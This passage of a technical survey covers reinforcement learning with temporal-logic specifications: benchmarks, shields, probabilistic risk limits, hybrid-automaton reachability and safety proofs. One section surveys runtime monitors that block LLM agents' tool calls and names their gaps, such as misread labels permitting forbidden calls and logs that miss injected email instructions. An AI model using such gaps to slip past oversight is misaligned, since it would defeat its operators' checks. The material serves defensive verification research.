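| RAD-embeddings | 91 → 79 | 92 → 69 | 96 → 75 |
| DeepLTL | 83 → 70 | 84 → 71 | 98 → 95 |
| GenZ-LTL | 98 → 94 | 98 → 96 | 100 → 100 |

Every method except GenZ-LTL did clearly worse on unseen formulas in at least two of the three environments. Some of the drop may be due to the length of these formulas rather than their novelty, since successful episodes took about twice as many steps on them. GenZ-LTL has an advantage on longer formulas because they only give it more subgoals of a familiar kind.

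Violations were more common on endless tasks. One of these, the two-station task with different labels, was to visit the blue and green zones infinitely often and never enter a yellow or magenta one. GCRL-LTL broke the safety requirement in 46% of episodes, DeepLTL in 34% and GenZ-LTL in 4%. Only GenZ-LTL treats safety as a separate constraint during training.

The benchmark also tested teams of agents that had each been trained alone. When several agents had to be in the same zone at the same time, GenZ-LTL succeeded in 69% of episodes, DeepLTL in 51% and GCRL-LTL in 44%. The agents could not communicate, so they could not wait for one another.

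In their survey of robot learning, Manganaris and colleagues point out that methods that handle many formulas sacrifice the formal soundness of the specification for versatility, and that these methods have often been tested on nothing harder than navigation.

### Gradients from a differentiable simulator

Most learners find out whether an action helps by trying it. A differentiable simulator can instead calculate how a small change in the action would change the next state, and so which way to adjust the policy. This is harder with labels such as "the robot is at P". A small movement usually doesn't change the label, so the label's derivative is 0 and doesn't show which way to adjust the policy.

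Bozkurt and colleagues replace each yes-or-no label with a probability that changes smoothly near the boundary. The automaton state then becomes a list of probabilities. If $u_i$ is the probability of automaton state $i$, the next probabilities are

$$u'_j = \sum_i u_i \cdot \Pr(\text{the label leads from } i \text{ to } j).$$

Suppose the automaton is in "wait for $p$" and the robot is just outside P, where the smoothed label gives $p$ a probability of 0.3. After the step, the automaton is in "wait for $d$" with probability 0.3 and in "wait for $p$" with probability 0.7. Moving slightly closer to P raises the probability of "wait for $d$", so the learner can now calculate which way to go. The rewards and discounts come from the earlier scheme with two discount factors and are weighted by the same probabilities.

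In one example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second must stop in a parking area without driving over grass. The nearer parking area lies 10 to 20 metres ahead, with grass directly behind it. With constant braking at $a$ metres per second squared, the car stops after $50/a$ metres, so it succeeds when $a$ is between 2.5 and 5. The ordinary reward jumps at those two values and is almost flat elsewhere. Smoothing rounds off the jumps but leaves the flat regions, where the simulator's precise derivatives still give the direction in which the reward increases.

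The experiments used the cart and pole and three robots with legs. The legged robots had to stay above a critical height, repeatedly rise above a safer height, speed up, and then stop. Two algorithms that use the simulator's derivatives reached near-optimal policies on all four systems. On the cart and pole, their return, which approximates the probability of satisfying the formula, passed 0.8 within 20 million steps. Of the two standard algorithms, Soft Actor-Critic learned nothing useful on that task, and PPO failed with one of five seeds. For much simpler formulas, all four algorithms passed 0.9 on every robot.

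The standard algorithms also received the smoothed rewards but performed the same. The improvement therefore comes from using the derivatives, which requires a simulator that supplies good ones.

### When the labels are wrong

These studies all assume the labels are correct. *SpecRLBench* takes them directly from the simulator's internal state, and *PlatoLTL* describes the assumption as usual in this field. A real robot has to work out from its sensors whether it is at P, and any guarantee then applies to its sensor readings.

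Small labeling errors can matter greatly over an infinite horizon. Suppose the two-station robot can also wait, and its camera mistakes D for P once in a thousand steps. If the robot waits at D forever, each mistake triggers an accepting transition, and the next correct reading returns the automaton to "wait for $p$". This happens infinitely often with probability 1, so the reported labels satisfy the formula even though the robot never leaves D.

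False alarms cause the opposite problem. If the camera mistakenly reports the stairs once in a million steps, every policy's automaton eventually enters the trap. The measured satisfaction probability is then 0 for all policies, so maximising it no longer distinguishes a good policy from a bad one.

One remedy is to track how likely each event is. Parac, Nodari and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments*, use Bayes' rule to turn sensor readings into probabilities. If a robot is at P in one step out of a hundred and its detector is right 99% of the time whether or not the robot is there, a report of P is correct only half the time. Their agent therefore keeps a probability for every state of its reward machine. It also learns the machine from past episodes, giving less weight to uncertain episodes, and learns a new machine when an episode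 doesn't seem to fit the current one. The agent performed about as well as agents with handmade reward machines and better than a network with a general-purpose memory.

*Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that learns the labels from camera images, using the task's rewards to infer what each symbol means. It performed comparably to an agent given the true labels. But the environment has to issue correct rewards during training, so something still has to recognise when the task is complete.

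### Learning without seeing the automaton state

An agent can also learn without being told the automaton state. In *Actor-Predictor Architecture for Reinforcement Learning with Formal Specification Objectives*, Brozovich, Zhang and Ying (2026) train two networks. The predictor takes the whole history of states and actions and estimates the probability that the agent will satisfy the requirement later in the episode. The actor chooses actions from the current state and the predictor's internal features. After each batch of episodes, the actor learns from the rewards, and the predictor learns from whether the agent went on to satisfy the requirement.

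Different automaton states usually mean different chances of success, so a good predictor of success has to keep track of something equivalent to the automaton state. Brozovich and colleagues prove this when the predictor's error is at most some $\varepsilon$ and, in every environment state, the success probabilities of any two automaton states differ by more than $4\varepsilon$. The predictions for two different automaton states then differ by more than $2\varepsilon$, while those for the same automaton state differ by at most $2\varepsilon$.

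The second condition fails early in training, when the agent almost never succeeds from any automaton state, and it can fail again when the agent almost always succeeds. For example, a robot halfway between the stations may be nearly certain to complete its next round trip in both "wait for $d$" and "wait for $p$", even though it has to turn in opposite directions in the two states. The theorem also covers only requirements that are met as soon as the automaton reaches an accepting state, so it does not apply to Büchi conditions.

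In practice, the predictor's features contained much more information than the theorem guarantees. A simulated four-legged robot had to visit two places repeatedly, give a response and avoid two hazards. A linear classifier recovered the automaton state from the features with 99.6% accuracy. Actor-Predictor's average reward was 0.091, compared with 0.072 and 0.057 for two methods that were given the automaton state. The better of those two varied considerably between seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.022. Actor-Predictor was the slowest of the three to converge.

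It can also learn tasks that no finite automaton can describe. One such task was to do errand $a$ some number of times and then errand $b$ the same number of times, which requires unlimited counting. Four of five training runs learned to do each errand nine times, and the fifth learned to do each only once. A baseline with a 137-state automaton that could count to 15 learned to do each errand twice.

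Actor-Predictor still needs correct labels during training, because a program has to check whether each episode satisfied the requirement. The agent acts without these labels.

### What the test episodes can prove

These experiments show that an automaton can enable networks to learn long tasks they otherwise fail at, and that the results depend heavily on how the automaton is used. They provide much less evidence about how safe any particular network is. On several tasks, GenZ-LTL had no violations in 100 episodes for each of five trained networks. For a single network, 100 episodes without a violation rule out, with 95% confidence, only violation rates above about 3%. The algorithm of Manganaris and colleagues succeeded in all 16 simulated episodes before controlling a real robot arm in a cabinet, but 16 successes rule out only failure rates above about 17% at the same confidence level.

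For endless tasks, the usual score is the average number of visits to accepting states in episodes without a violation. Like an average reward, this measures how often the agent succeeds, so readers also need the violation rate. Even GenZ-LTL's 4% risk per episode in the zone environment would reduce the satisfaction probability to 0 over an endless run if the risk stayed constant.

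## Automata as hard constraints during learning

Most of the agents described so far learn to avoid violations by committing them. If the two-station robot tries "fast" and "slow" equally often while it learns, it falls once every 20 steps on average. On a real staircase, it would be better to restrict the robot's actions with the automaton and use an ordinary reward to train it to choose among the allowed ones.

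### Four ways to use the automaton

Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected discounted reward of a policy $\pi$, for a reward such as 1 per arrival at a station. The automaton for a formula $\varphi$ can enter the agent's problem in four ways:

- As the objective, where the agent maximises $\Pr_\pi(\varphi)$ and ignores $J$.
- As a constraint, where the agent maximises $J(\pi)$ subject to $\Pr_\pi(\varphi) \ge c$.
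- As the first item in a strict order of priorities. With a safety formula $\psi$ at the top, the agent first finds the set $\Pi_1$ of policies that maximise $\Pr_\pi(\psi)$, then the set $\Pi_2$ of policies in $\Pi_1$ that maximise $\Pr_\pi(\varphi)$, and finally maximises $J(\pi)$ within $\Pi_2$.
- As a shield, which gives a set of allowed actions for every product state. The agent maximises $J(\pi)$ over policies that use only allowed actions, and the restriction also applies to every policy it tries during training.

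At $\gamma = 0.8$, the robot earns 3.2 by always going fast and 2.5 by always going slow. With $\varphi$ as the objective, it always goes slow. With the constraint $c = 0.9$, the best policy goes fast once and then always goes slow, which earns $0.9\,(1 + 0.8 \cdot 2.5) = 2.7$. A strict order with $\mathsf{G}\neg s$ at the top and a shield both give "always slow", but only the shield prevents falls during training.

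Ranking formulas in strict order of priority can give a different result from combining them into one. In a grid example by Bozkurt, the safety formula forbids the robot from spending two consecutive steps in a certain cell, and the second formula requires it to reach the other side and keep visiting a target there. The route through that cell always reaches the target but breaks the safety rule with probability 0.2. The other route never breaks the rule, but the robot gets stuck on the way with probability 0.36. A learner that maximises the probability of satisfying both formulas takes the first route, which satisfies both with probability 0.8, compared with 0.64 for the other. A learner that puts safety first takes the second route.

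Under a strict order, a learner gives up any amount of a lower goal for the smallest gain in a higher one. But it can't distinguish very small gains from errors in its estimates, so Bozkurt's algorithm treats actions as equally good if their estimated values differ by less than a tolerance. The convergence theorem requires this tolerance to be small enough for the environment.

### How to build a shield

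Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, brought shields into reinforcement learning. Two years earlier, Bloem and others had proposed them for reactive systems in general. The construction has five steps:

1. Translate the safety formula into a deterministic automaton with safe and unsafe states. For $\mathsf{G}\neg s$, these are "ok" and "trap".
2. Write an abstract model of the environment, which lists the labels that can follow each action. It needs no probabilities and can merge many states into one, but it must include everything that can really happen. For the robot, "fast" from D can lead to P or S, and "slow" from D can lead to D or P. The actions at P mirror these.
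3. Combine the automaton and the model into a game. Its states are pairs, as in the product MDP, but an opponent now picks the outcome of each action from those the model lists. The agent wins if the automaton never enters an unsafe state.
4. Compute the winning region $W$, the set of game states from which the agent can win. Start with the set $W_0$ of all safe game states and repeatedly remove those in which every action could lead outside the set:
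$$W_{i+1} = \{g \in W_i : \text{some action has all its outcomes in } W_i\}.$$
Stop when nothing changes.
5. In each state of $W$, allow exactly the actions whose outcomes all lie in $W$.

For the robot, $W_0$ contains (D, ok) and (P, ok). "Slow" keeps the robot within these two states, so step 4 removes nothing. "Fast" can lead to (S, trap), so the shield blocks it at both stations and allows only "slow". The shield would block "fast" even if it caused a fall only once in a million crossings.

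Because of step 4, the shield also blocks actions that could make a later violation unavoidable. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve adds 1 to 2 litres per second, users draw 0 to 1 litres per second, and the valve must stay in each new position for at least three seconds. The resulting game has 602 states. The shield blocks opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Opening it at 94 litres would not cause an immediate violation, but three seconds at 2 litres per second could fill the tank before the valve was allowed to close.

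The shield can either give the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses or replace a forbidden choice. With the list, the agent faces an ordinary MDP with fewer actions. With replacement, the designer must decide whether a rejected choice gives the agent a penalty or the reward of the action that replaced it. Either way, the agent's final policy may still propose forbidden actions, so the shield has to stay in place after training.

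Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible. For every action it blocks, some environment that fits the abstract model would make a later violation possible whatever the agent did next. Both this result and the safety guarantee depend on the model. If "slow" has a hidden flaw that the model omits, the shield allows "slow" and the robot eventually falls. (For a machine that moves according to differential equations, the winning region can come from reachability analysis instead.)

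### Why blocking actions does not enforce liveness

The robot's shield happens to guarantee the whole formula $\varphi$, because it leaves only the action "slow". If the robot could also wait, the shield would allow it, because waiting never causes a fall. The robot could then wait at D forever, violating $\mathsf{G}\mathsf{F}p$ without ever choosing a forbidden action.

A shield for $\mathsf{G}\mathsf{F}p$ would have to forbid waiting at some point, but no finite wait violates the formula. If the shield blocks only actions that make success impossible, it always permits another step of waiting, so the robot can wait forever. If it blocks waiting after 100 steps, it enforces a safety property stricter than $\mathsf{G}\mathsf{F}p$, which excludes robots that wait 101 steps and then cross. The underlying difference is that every achievable safety property has a unique most permissive controller,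 which allows everything that any other safe controller allows, but liveness properties generally don't (Corsi, Mallik and colleagues, 2025, *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*).

A shield can still keep an agent able to meet its liveness goals, though it doesn't force the agent to meet them. *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) builds shields from GR(1) formulas, a part of LTL in which assumptions about the environment imply guarantees by the agent. Both the assumptions and the guarantees can contain safety rules and goals to meet infinitely often. The shield blocks any action after which the environment could prevent the agent from meeting its goals, such as entering a room that might have no exit.

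Their system also repairs the formula when an assumption turns out to be false. In one example, a mine pump must run when the water is high and stay off when there is methane. The formula assumes that the two never occur together. If they do, the shield has no correct action. The system then weakens the assumption and, if no controller can satisfy the resulting formula, weakens the guarantees as well.

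*Optimizing Rewards while meeting ω-regular Constraints* (Zeitler, Miller and colleagues, 2024) imposes liveness on the whole policy instead of on single actions. The agent must maximise a discounted reward among the policies that satisfy an omega-regular formula with probability 1. For safety formulas, a best policy exists whenever the formula can be satisfied with probability 1, but for liveness formulas there may be no best policy. Suppose the robot earns 1 for each step it waits at D, with $\gamma = 0.9$, and must satisfy $\mathsf{G}\mathsf{F}p$. Waiting forever earns 10 but violates the formula. Every policy that satisfies the formula earns less than 10 and could earn more by waiting longer before first leaving D.

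Zeitler and colleagues prove that two kinds of policy come arbitrarily close to the best possible reward. Both avoid every action that would make it impossible to satisfy the formula with probability 1.

- One kind collects as much reward as it can for $k$ steps and then switches for good to a policy that satisfies the formula. In the example, 66 steps of waiting are enough to come within 0.01 of 10.
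- The other kind is positional but random. It waits with a probability slightly below 1 at each step, so it leaves D with probability 1 after every visit.

If the transition probabilities are known, an algorithm can find a nearly optimal policy in polynomial time. Bozkurt's algorithm also relies on randomness. In the grid example, it chose randomly among the acceptable actions 5% of the time and earned a reward of about 85 out of a possible 88 after reaching the rewarded cell.

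When the probabilities are unknown, Zeitler and colleagues turn the constraint into a reward. The agent gets a large penalty if it has not reached the success state by a deadline. After an initial period, each visit to a target state leads to the success state with a small probability, much like the sink used for Büchi rewards. Suitable parameters always exist, but they depend on the environment.

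The method was tested on three tasks in which aircraft follow a leader. In the hardest, two aircraft had to keep taking turns in one small region without coming too close to each other. With this reward, the best policies found by PPO, a standard algorithm, succeeded in 100% of episodes on all three tasks. CPO, an algorithm designed for constraints, reached 100%, 0% and 12%, although it had less training. Success in finite episodes is not proof that a policy will always succeed, and the method does not restrict what the agent does during training.

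### Shields that permit some risk

Sometimes every action carries some risk. When the robot stands at the door E and must pass the stairs to reach D, both "fast" and "careful" can cause a fall. The winning region then excludes the door, and the shield has no action to allow. The designer can instead set a limit $\nu$ on the probability of ever falling.

A simple approach allows an action if it is only slightly riskier than the safest one, but these small risks add up. If the rule allows an extra 0.1 risk on each crossing, the two-station robot may go fast every time, in which case it is certain to fall eventually.

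*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) proves that for every limit on the probability of failure strictly between 0 and 1, there are environments in which no shield can both keep every policy within the limit and leave every safe policy alone. Suppose the limit is 0.5 and a conveyor belt carries a robot to one of two rooms, with probability 0.5 each. Each room has a safe exit and a hatch through which the robot is certain to fall. A policy that uses the hatch in only one room is safe because the robot falls with probability 0.5, but under a policy that uses both hatches, it always falls. In either room, the shield has no record of what the robot would have done in the other. If the shield allows both hatches, it permits the unsafe policy, and if it blocks either one, it interferes with the safe policy that uses only that hatch.

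An "optimistic" shield calculates the risk as if the agent would act as safely as possible everywhere else. It never interferes with a safe policy, but it can let the total risk exceed the limit. With a limit of $\nu = 0.1$, the two-station robot can first go slow, which leaves it at D or P with probability 0.5 each. The shield counts only half of the later risk on each branch, so it allows two fast crossings on both branches, and the robot falls with probability 0.19. A "pessimistic" shield calculates the risk as if the agent would act as unsafely as possible everywhere else. It keeps every policy within the limit, but in experiments it was no more permissive than a classical shield.

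Heck and colleagues therefore build up a list of permitted choices from the agent's history. The shield starts with only the safest actions. It then adds a choice the agent has tried to make if even the worst policy permitted by the enlarged list would stay within the limit. An online version updates the list after each episode. Updating it during an episode would break the guarantee, because the shield would permit the hatch in whichever room the robot had reached.

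In a drone-delivery model with 1,859 states and a risk limit of 0.2, an agent that ignored safety crashed with probability 0.24. A classical shield removed the risk but allowed only 21% of the agent's choices. The rule that evaluates each action separately allowed all of them and left the risk at 0.24. The online shield allowed 54% with a risk of 0.16, and the one built from earlier records allowed 66% with a risk of 0.20. In a few other cases, the simple rule happened to stay within the limit and allowed more choices than the new shields.

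Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, give the agent a risk budget $b$, which it must divide among the possible outcomes of each action. If $v(y)$ is the budget it assigns to outcome $y$, the shield requires

$$\sum_y p(y \mid x, a)\, v(y) \le b,$$

and each $v(y)$ must cover at least the risk that is unavoidable from $y$. At the bottom of the stairs, that is 1. With $b = 0.1$, a fast crossing uses $0.1 \cdot 1$ and leaves nothing for the future, so the robot must go slow from then on. If it goes slow first, the two branches have to share the budget, which prevents the optimistic shield's mistake.

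When the probabilities are unknown, this shield estimates an interval for each one and requires the inequality to hold for the worst values in the intervals. Suppose the budget is 0.11 and the true risk of "fast" is 0.1. After 1,000 simulated fast crossings with 100 falls, the 95% interval reaches about 0.12, so the shield blocks "fast". After 10,000 crossings with 1,000 falls, the interval reaches only 0.106, so the shield allows "fast". Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that if the intervals contain the true probabilities, every policy the shield permits stays within the limit.

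In experiments with up to 20,000 samples per state-action pair, these robust shields met the required safety level, while shields based on simple estimates often failed with small or moderate sample sizes. The robust shields reduced reward when data were scarce, and with very few samples no shield could be built. Each safety measurement used only 15 episodes and three random seeds, so the proof is stronger evidence of safety than the experiments.

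*RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) combines a task policy, which pursues the reward, with a backup policy, which minimises the probability of a violation. At step $t$, the agent takes the task policy's action only if doing so and then following the backup policy carries a violation risk below $\varepsilon_t$. Otherwise it takes the backup policy's action. The method covers all regular safety properties, those whose violations a finite automaton can recognise.

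The step limits $\varepsilon_t$ must add up to at most the total limit $\varepsilon$. One choice is $\varepsilon_t = 6\varepsilon/(\pi^2(t+1)^2)$, where $\pi \approx 3.14$. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the first limit is about 0.061 and later ones are smaller, so the robot can never go fast, even though the total limit would allow one fast crossing. Goodall and Belardinelli describe a less cautious version that subtracts only the immediate risk of each action from what remains of $\varepsilon$.

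The shield's safety theorem needs a stronger condition than the stated one, which does not count the backup's own risk. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the only possible first action carries a risk of 0.09, and the second step offers an action with a risk of 0.015, just below that step's limit. The shield allows both, and the total risk is about 0.104, which exceeds $\varepsilon$. The guarantee holds if the backup's initial risk and all the step limits add up to at most $\varepsilon$.

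When the probabilities were known, the method earned more reward in all four test environments than ProbShield, an earlier shield that also divides a budget among outcomes. In one environment its measured safety was 0.951, below the required 0.96 but within the margin of error. A neural version also had few violations in the video game Seaquest, where one rule required a submarine to surface within 30 steps of picking up a diver. The neural version's guarantee holds only if its learned model of the game is accurate enough.

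The table shows what each shield requires. $H$ is a number of steps within which the risk of any dangerous action must become apparent. If a robot falls on average once in a million slow crossings, $H$ would have to cover more than 100,000 crossings before the cumulative risk of a fall reached 0.1.

| Shield | Knowledge required | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | every possible outcome of each action, without probabilities | no violations, during or after training |
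| Built from the agent's history | all transition probabilities | risk within the limit from the first episode |
| Robust | a simulator, and either the possible transitions or a minimum probability | risk within the limit, with a chosen confidence |
| Recovery-based, exact | all transition probabilities | risk within the limit from the start, if the backup's risk is counted |
| Recovery-based, with a learned model | $H$, and many trials of every action in every state | the same with high probability, but only after those trials |
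| Recovery-based, without a model | $H$ | the same, but only once learning has converged |

### Temporal-logic rules for language-model agents

Language-model agents act by calling tools, such as a mail program or a database, and a monitor can check each call before it runs. A typical rule forbids the agent to send a report before someone has approved it. In *MENTOR* (2026), language models translate a written manual into LTL formulas about the order of calls and into limits on their arguments. The system blocks a call that breaks a rule and tells the agent which call must come first or how to correct the arguments.

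These monitors have the same limits as other shields. *VIGIL* (2026), a similar system, cites Fred Schneider's result that a monitor able only to watch a program and stop it can enforce only safety properties. Designers may seldom need more in practice, since all 15 agent policies examined in *Agentproof* (2026) are safety properties. MENTOR also handles duties that the agent must fulfil before it declares a task done. It turns each duty into a safety rule by blocking the word "done" until the duty is fulfilled, although the agent could still carry on forever without finishing.

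Evaluations of these systems have been narrow. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) reports how many of six unsafe calls went ahead and how many of two safe calls the monitors blocked. The calls came from fixed scripts, not a language model. A temporal monitor checked approvals, and a second monitor checked the text and destination of a report. When used alone, the second monitor missed absent and outdated approvals, while the temporal monitor could not detect an error in the report's content. The evaluation tests the blocking mechanism but not how a real agent behaves after a refusal.

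Monitoring speed is unlikely to be an obstacle, since the monitors in *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) took microseconds per event, far less than a language model needs to produce a call. Labeling errors are a bigger problem. MENTOR uses another language model to decide which propositions are true when a tool returns ordinary text, so a misreading can make the monitor allow a forbidden call.

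*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) replayed recorded agent runs from two security benchmarks to test whether temporal rules would detect harmful sequences of tool calls and how many false alarms they would raise. The results depended as much on what the recordings contained as on what the rules could express. For example, a formula can't be used to distinguish a user's instruction from one in an incoming email if the log doesn't record where the instruction came from.

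## Reachability constraints on hybrid automata

A shield built from a finite list of outcomes suits a robot that is either at a station or at the bottom of the stairs. While a robot is rolling towards the stairs, its safety depends on both its position and its speed. *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner, 2026) gives the example of a car one metre from a wall, which is safe if parked but not if it is going too fast to brake in time. Engineers model such motion with differential equations and require that no motion the model allows ever reaches an unsafe state.

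### Modes, flows and jumps

A hybrid automaton describes a system that moves continuously and sometimes switches to a different way of moving. In *The Theory of Hybrid Automata*, a 1996 paper by Thomas Henzinger, the switching represents a controller and the continuous motion represents the machine it controls. Definitions differ in detail, but a hybrid automaton usually has these parts:

- a finite set of modes, and real-valued variables $z = (z_1, \ldots, z_n)$
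- a set of initial states, where a state is a mode together with values for the variables
- for each mode $q$, a flow $\dot z = f_q(z)$, the differential equation that the variables obey in that mode
- for each mode, an invariant, a condition that must hold for as long as the system stays there
- jumps between modes, each with a guard, the condition under which the jump is possible, and a reset, which sets the new values of the variables.

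A guard only permits a jump, but an invariant can force one because the system must leave the mode before the invariant fails.

Suppose a robot drives along a corridor towards stairs 12 m from the corridor's start. It travels at 2 m/s, makes a decision every 0.5 s and brakes at 1 m/s². Let $x$ be its position, $v$ its speed and $t$ the time since its last decision. The robot starts in "cruise" mode, somewhere in the first metre, with $v = 2$ and $t = 0$.

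| Mode | Flow | Invariant | Jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| cruise | $\dot x = v,\ \dot v = 0,\ \dot t = 1$ | $t \le 0.5$ | if $t = 0.5$ and $x \le 9$, back to cruise with $t := 0$; if $t = 0.5$, to brake |
| brake | $\dot x = v,\ \dot v = -1$ | $v \ge 0$ | none; the model ends when the robot stops |

The limit of 9 m comes from the stopping distance. A robot that decides to cruise travels 1 m before it can decide again, and braking from 2 m/s then takes $v^2/2 = 2$ m.

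A run alternates between flowing and jumping:

$$(q_0, z_0) \xrightarrow{\ \tau_0\ } (q_0, z_0') \xrightarrow{\text{jump}} (q_1, z_1) \xrightarrow{\ \tau_1\ } (q_1, z_1') \xrightarrow{\text{jump}} \cdots$$

where $\tau_i$ is the time spent between jumps. One run of the robot starts at 0 m, cruises for 5 s to 10 m, brakes for 2 s and stops at exactly 12 m.

The reachable set $\text{Reach}(H)$ of a hybrid automaton $H$ contains every state that occurs on some run. If $U$ is the set of unsafe states, here those with $x > 12$, the safety constraint is

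$$\text{Reach}(H) \cap U = \emptyset.$$

At any decision point up to 9 m, the learner can choose whether the robot cruises or brakes. The constraint applies to every run, so it covers every policy the learner might try, including a random one.

### What no algorithm can decide

No algorithm can determine for every hybrid automaton whether it can reach an unsafe state. Mitra explains in *Reachability analysis* that Henzinger, Kopke, Puri and Varaiya proved this in 1995 even for rectangular automata, in which constants bound each variable's rate of change. Their proof uses two-counter machines, which are very simple computers that can run any program. A real variable can store a counter's value $n$ as $2^{-n}$, so the automaton can simulate the machine and enter the unsafe state exactly when the program halts. An algorithm that decided reachability would therefore solve the halting problem,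 which no algorithm can do.

Reachability is decidable for some narrower classes of hybrid automata. One is timed automata, in which every variable is a clock that runs at rate 1. Another is initialised rectangular automata, in which the bounds on a variable's rate can change only at a jump that also resets the variable. *Time-bounded Reachability for Hybrid Automata* (Brihaye, Doyen and colleagues, 2012) studies rectangular automata whose rates are never negative, for which reachability within a fixed time is decidable.

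The braking robot's position changes at rate $v$, which is itself a variable, so the robot is not rectangular. A rectangular model can still enclose its behaviour by dividing the 2 s of braking into $n$ equal phases and allowing the speed in each phase to take any value between its true values at the start and the end. This model has non-negative rates and stops within 7 s, so the time-bounded result applies. But its longest braking distance is $2 + 2/n$ metres. With four phases, the modelled robot can pass the edge by half a metre, so a designer who relied on the model would have to lower the cruising limit from 9 m to 8.5 m.

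### Computing the reachable set

A reachability tool starts from the set of initial states, computes a set that contains every state the flow can reach in a short time step, discards states that violate the invariant, and repeats. Where the set overlaps a guard, the tool applies the reset and continues in the next mode. For a linear flow $\dot z = Az$, the states after a step of length $\delta$ are exactly $e^{A\delta}R$, where $R$ is the set before the step. The states reached during the step form a more complicated shape, which tools enclose in boxes or other simple sets.

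If the enclosure does not intersect $U$, neither does the true reachable set, but an intersection is inconclusive. The braking robot's reachable set extends to exactly 12 m, so an enclosure even one centimetre too large fails to prove the robot safe. *Divide and Conquer* (2017) gives undecidability as the reason for settling for such over-approximations.

The errors can grow quickly. *Algorithmic Verification of Continuous and Hybrid Systems* (2014) explains that tools often merge several sets that cross a guard before continuing, which makes the enclosure looser. Suppose a tool puts all the states of a robot braking from 10 m into one box. The box contains $(x, v) = (10, 2)$ and $(12, 0)$, so it also contains $(12, 2)$, where the robot is at the edge at full speed and would stop at 14 m.

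The analysis is also limited in time. The tools in *Parallel Reachability Analysis for Hybrid Systems* (2016) compute reachable states up to a time horizon, and *Symmetry Abstractions for Hybrid Systems and their Applications* (2020) defines a reachable set for runs with at most $J$ jumps. A seven-second horizon covers every run of the braking robot, but verifying a robot that patrols forever requires an argument that covers unlimited time.

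### Barrier certificates

A barrier certificate proves safety for unlimited time without computing the reachable set. It is a function $B$ of the state with four properties:

- $B \le 0$ in every initial state.
- $B > 0$ in every unsafe state.
- $B$ never increases along a flow.
- No jump leads from a state with $B \le 0$ to one with $B > 0$.

A run then starts with $B \le 0$ and can never get to an unsafe state. For the robot, one such function is

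$$B_{\text{brake}} = x + \frac{v^2}{2} - 12, \qquad B_{\text{cruise}} = x - 2t - 9.$$

While the robot brakes, $B$ changes at rate $\dot x + v\dot v = v - v = 0$. While it cruises, the rate is $2 - 2 = 0$. A jump back to "cruise" requires $x \le 9$ and sets $t$ to 0, so $B = x - 9 \le 0$ afterwards. A jump to "brake" leaves $B$ unchanged, since both formulas give $x - 10$ at $t = 0.5$ and $v = 2$. Initially, $B$ is at most $-8$. Beyond 12 m, it is positive in both modes.

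Checking a certificate is much easier than finding one. Software can search for one among polynomials of a fixed degree, but a failed search doesn't show that the system is unsafe. The related control barrier functions apply to systems whose actions have not yet been chosen, and require only that some available action keep the state on the safe side of the barrier.

### The worst future state

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability instead calculates how bad things will get if the controller does its best. Let $h(z)$ measure the violation in state $z$, with positive values meaning unsafe. For the robot, $h = x - 12$. The safety value is

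$$V(z) = \min_{\pi}\, \max_{t \ge 0}\, h(z_t),$$

where $z_t$ is the state at time $t$ under policy $\pi$, starting from $z$. If $V(z) \le 0$, some policy stays safe for ever. If $V(z) > 0$, none does. Where wind or another disturbance can interfere, the maximum also ranges over everything it could do.

For decisions at fixed intervals, write $F(z, a)$ for the state that follows action $a$. Then

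$$Q(z, a) = \max\{h(z),\, V(F(z, a))\}, \qquad V(z) = \min_a Q(z, a).$$

In continuous time, the recursion becomes a Hamilton-Jacobi partial differential equation. At 2 m/s, the robot has $Q(x, \text{cruise}) = x - 9$ and $Q(x, \text{brake}) = x - 10$. Cruising is therefore safe up to 9 m, and only braking is safe between 9 and 10 m. Beyond 10 m, both values are positive, so the robot will pass the edge whatever it does.

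The states with $V \le 0$ form the largest set in which a controller can guarantee safety, whereas a barrier certificate may cover only part of it. However, $V$ is hard to compute for systems with many variables. Solvers usually store it on a grid, and with 100 values per variable, two variables need 10,000 points and six need a trillion.

### Proof in differential dynamic logic

Differential dynamic logic is a logic for proving statements about hybrid systems written as programs. *Dynamic Logics of Dynamical Systems* (2012) shows how to turn any hybrid automaton into such a program. The program $\alpha;\beta$ runs $\alpha$ and then $\beta$, $\alpha \cup \beta$ runs either one, $\alpha^*$ repeats $\alpha$ any number of times, and the test $?P$ ends the run if $P$ is false. The formula $[\alpha]P$ means that $P$ holds after every run of $\alpha$.

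A slightly more flexible version of the robot, which can resume cruising after it has slowed down, is

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Ctrl} &\equiv (a := -1)\ \cup\ \big(?(x + 0.5v + v^2/2 \le 12);\ a := 0\big) \\
\text{Plant} &\equiv t := 0;\ \{\dot x = v,\ \dot v = a,\ \dot t = 1 \ \&\ t \le 0.5 \wedge v \ge 0\},
\end{aligned}$$

where the condition after "&" has to hold throughout the motion. At 2 m/s the test allows cruising up to 9 m, and at 1 m/s up to 11 m. The safety claim is

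$$x + v^2/2 \le 12 \ \rightarrow\ [(\text{Ctrl}; \text{Plant})^*]\; x \le 12.$$

The proof uses a loop invariant, a condition that is true at the start, remains true after each repetition and implies safety. Here $x + v^2/2 \le 12$ works. Braking leaves the left side unchanged, and cruising adds at most $0.5v$, which the test already accounts for.

The same proof can cover a whole family of machines. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, use a model of a train that must stop by position $e$, accelerates at $A$, brakes at $B$ and makes a decision at least every $T$ seconds. The train may accelerate if

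$$x + vT + \frac{AT^2}{2} + \frac{(v + AT)^2}{2B} \le e,$$

and the proof holds for all positive $A$, $B$ and $T$. Someone has to find the invariant, though, and undecidability means that no prover can settle every claim by itself.

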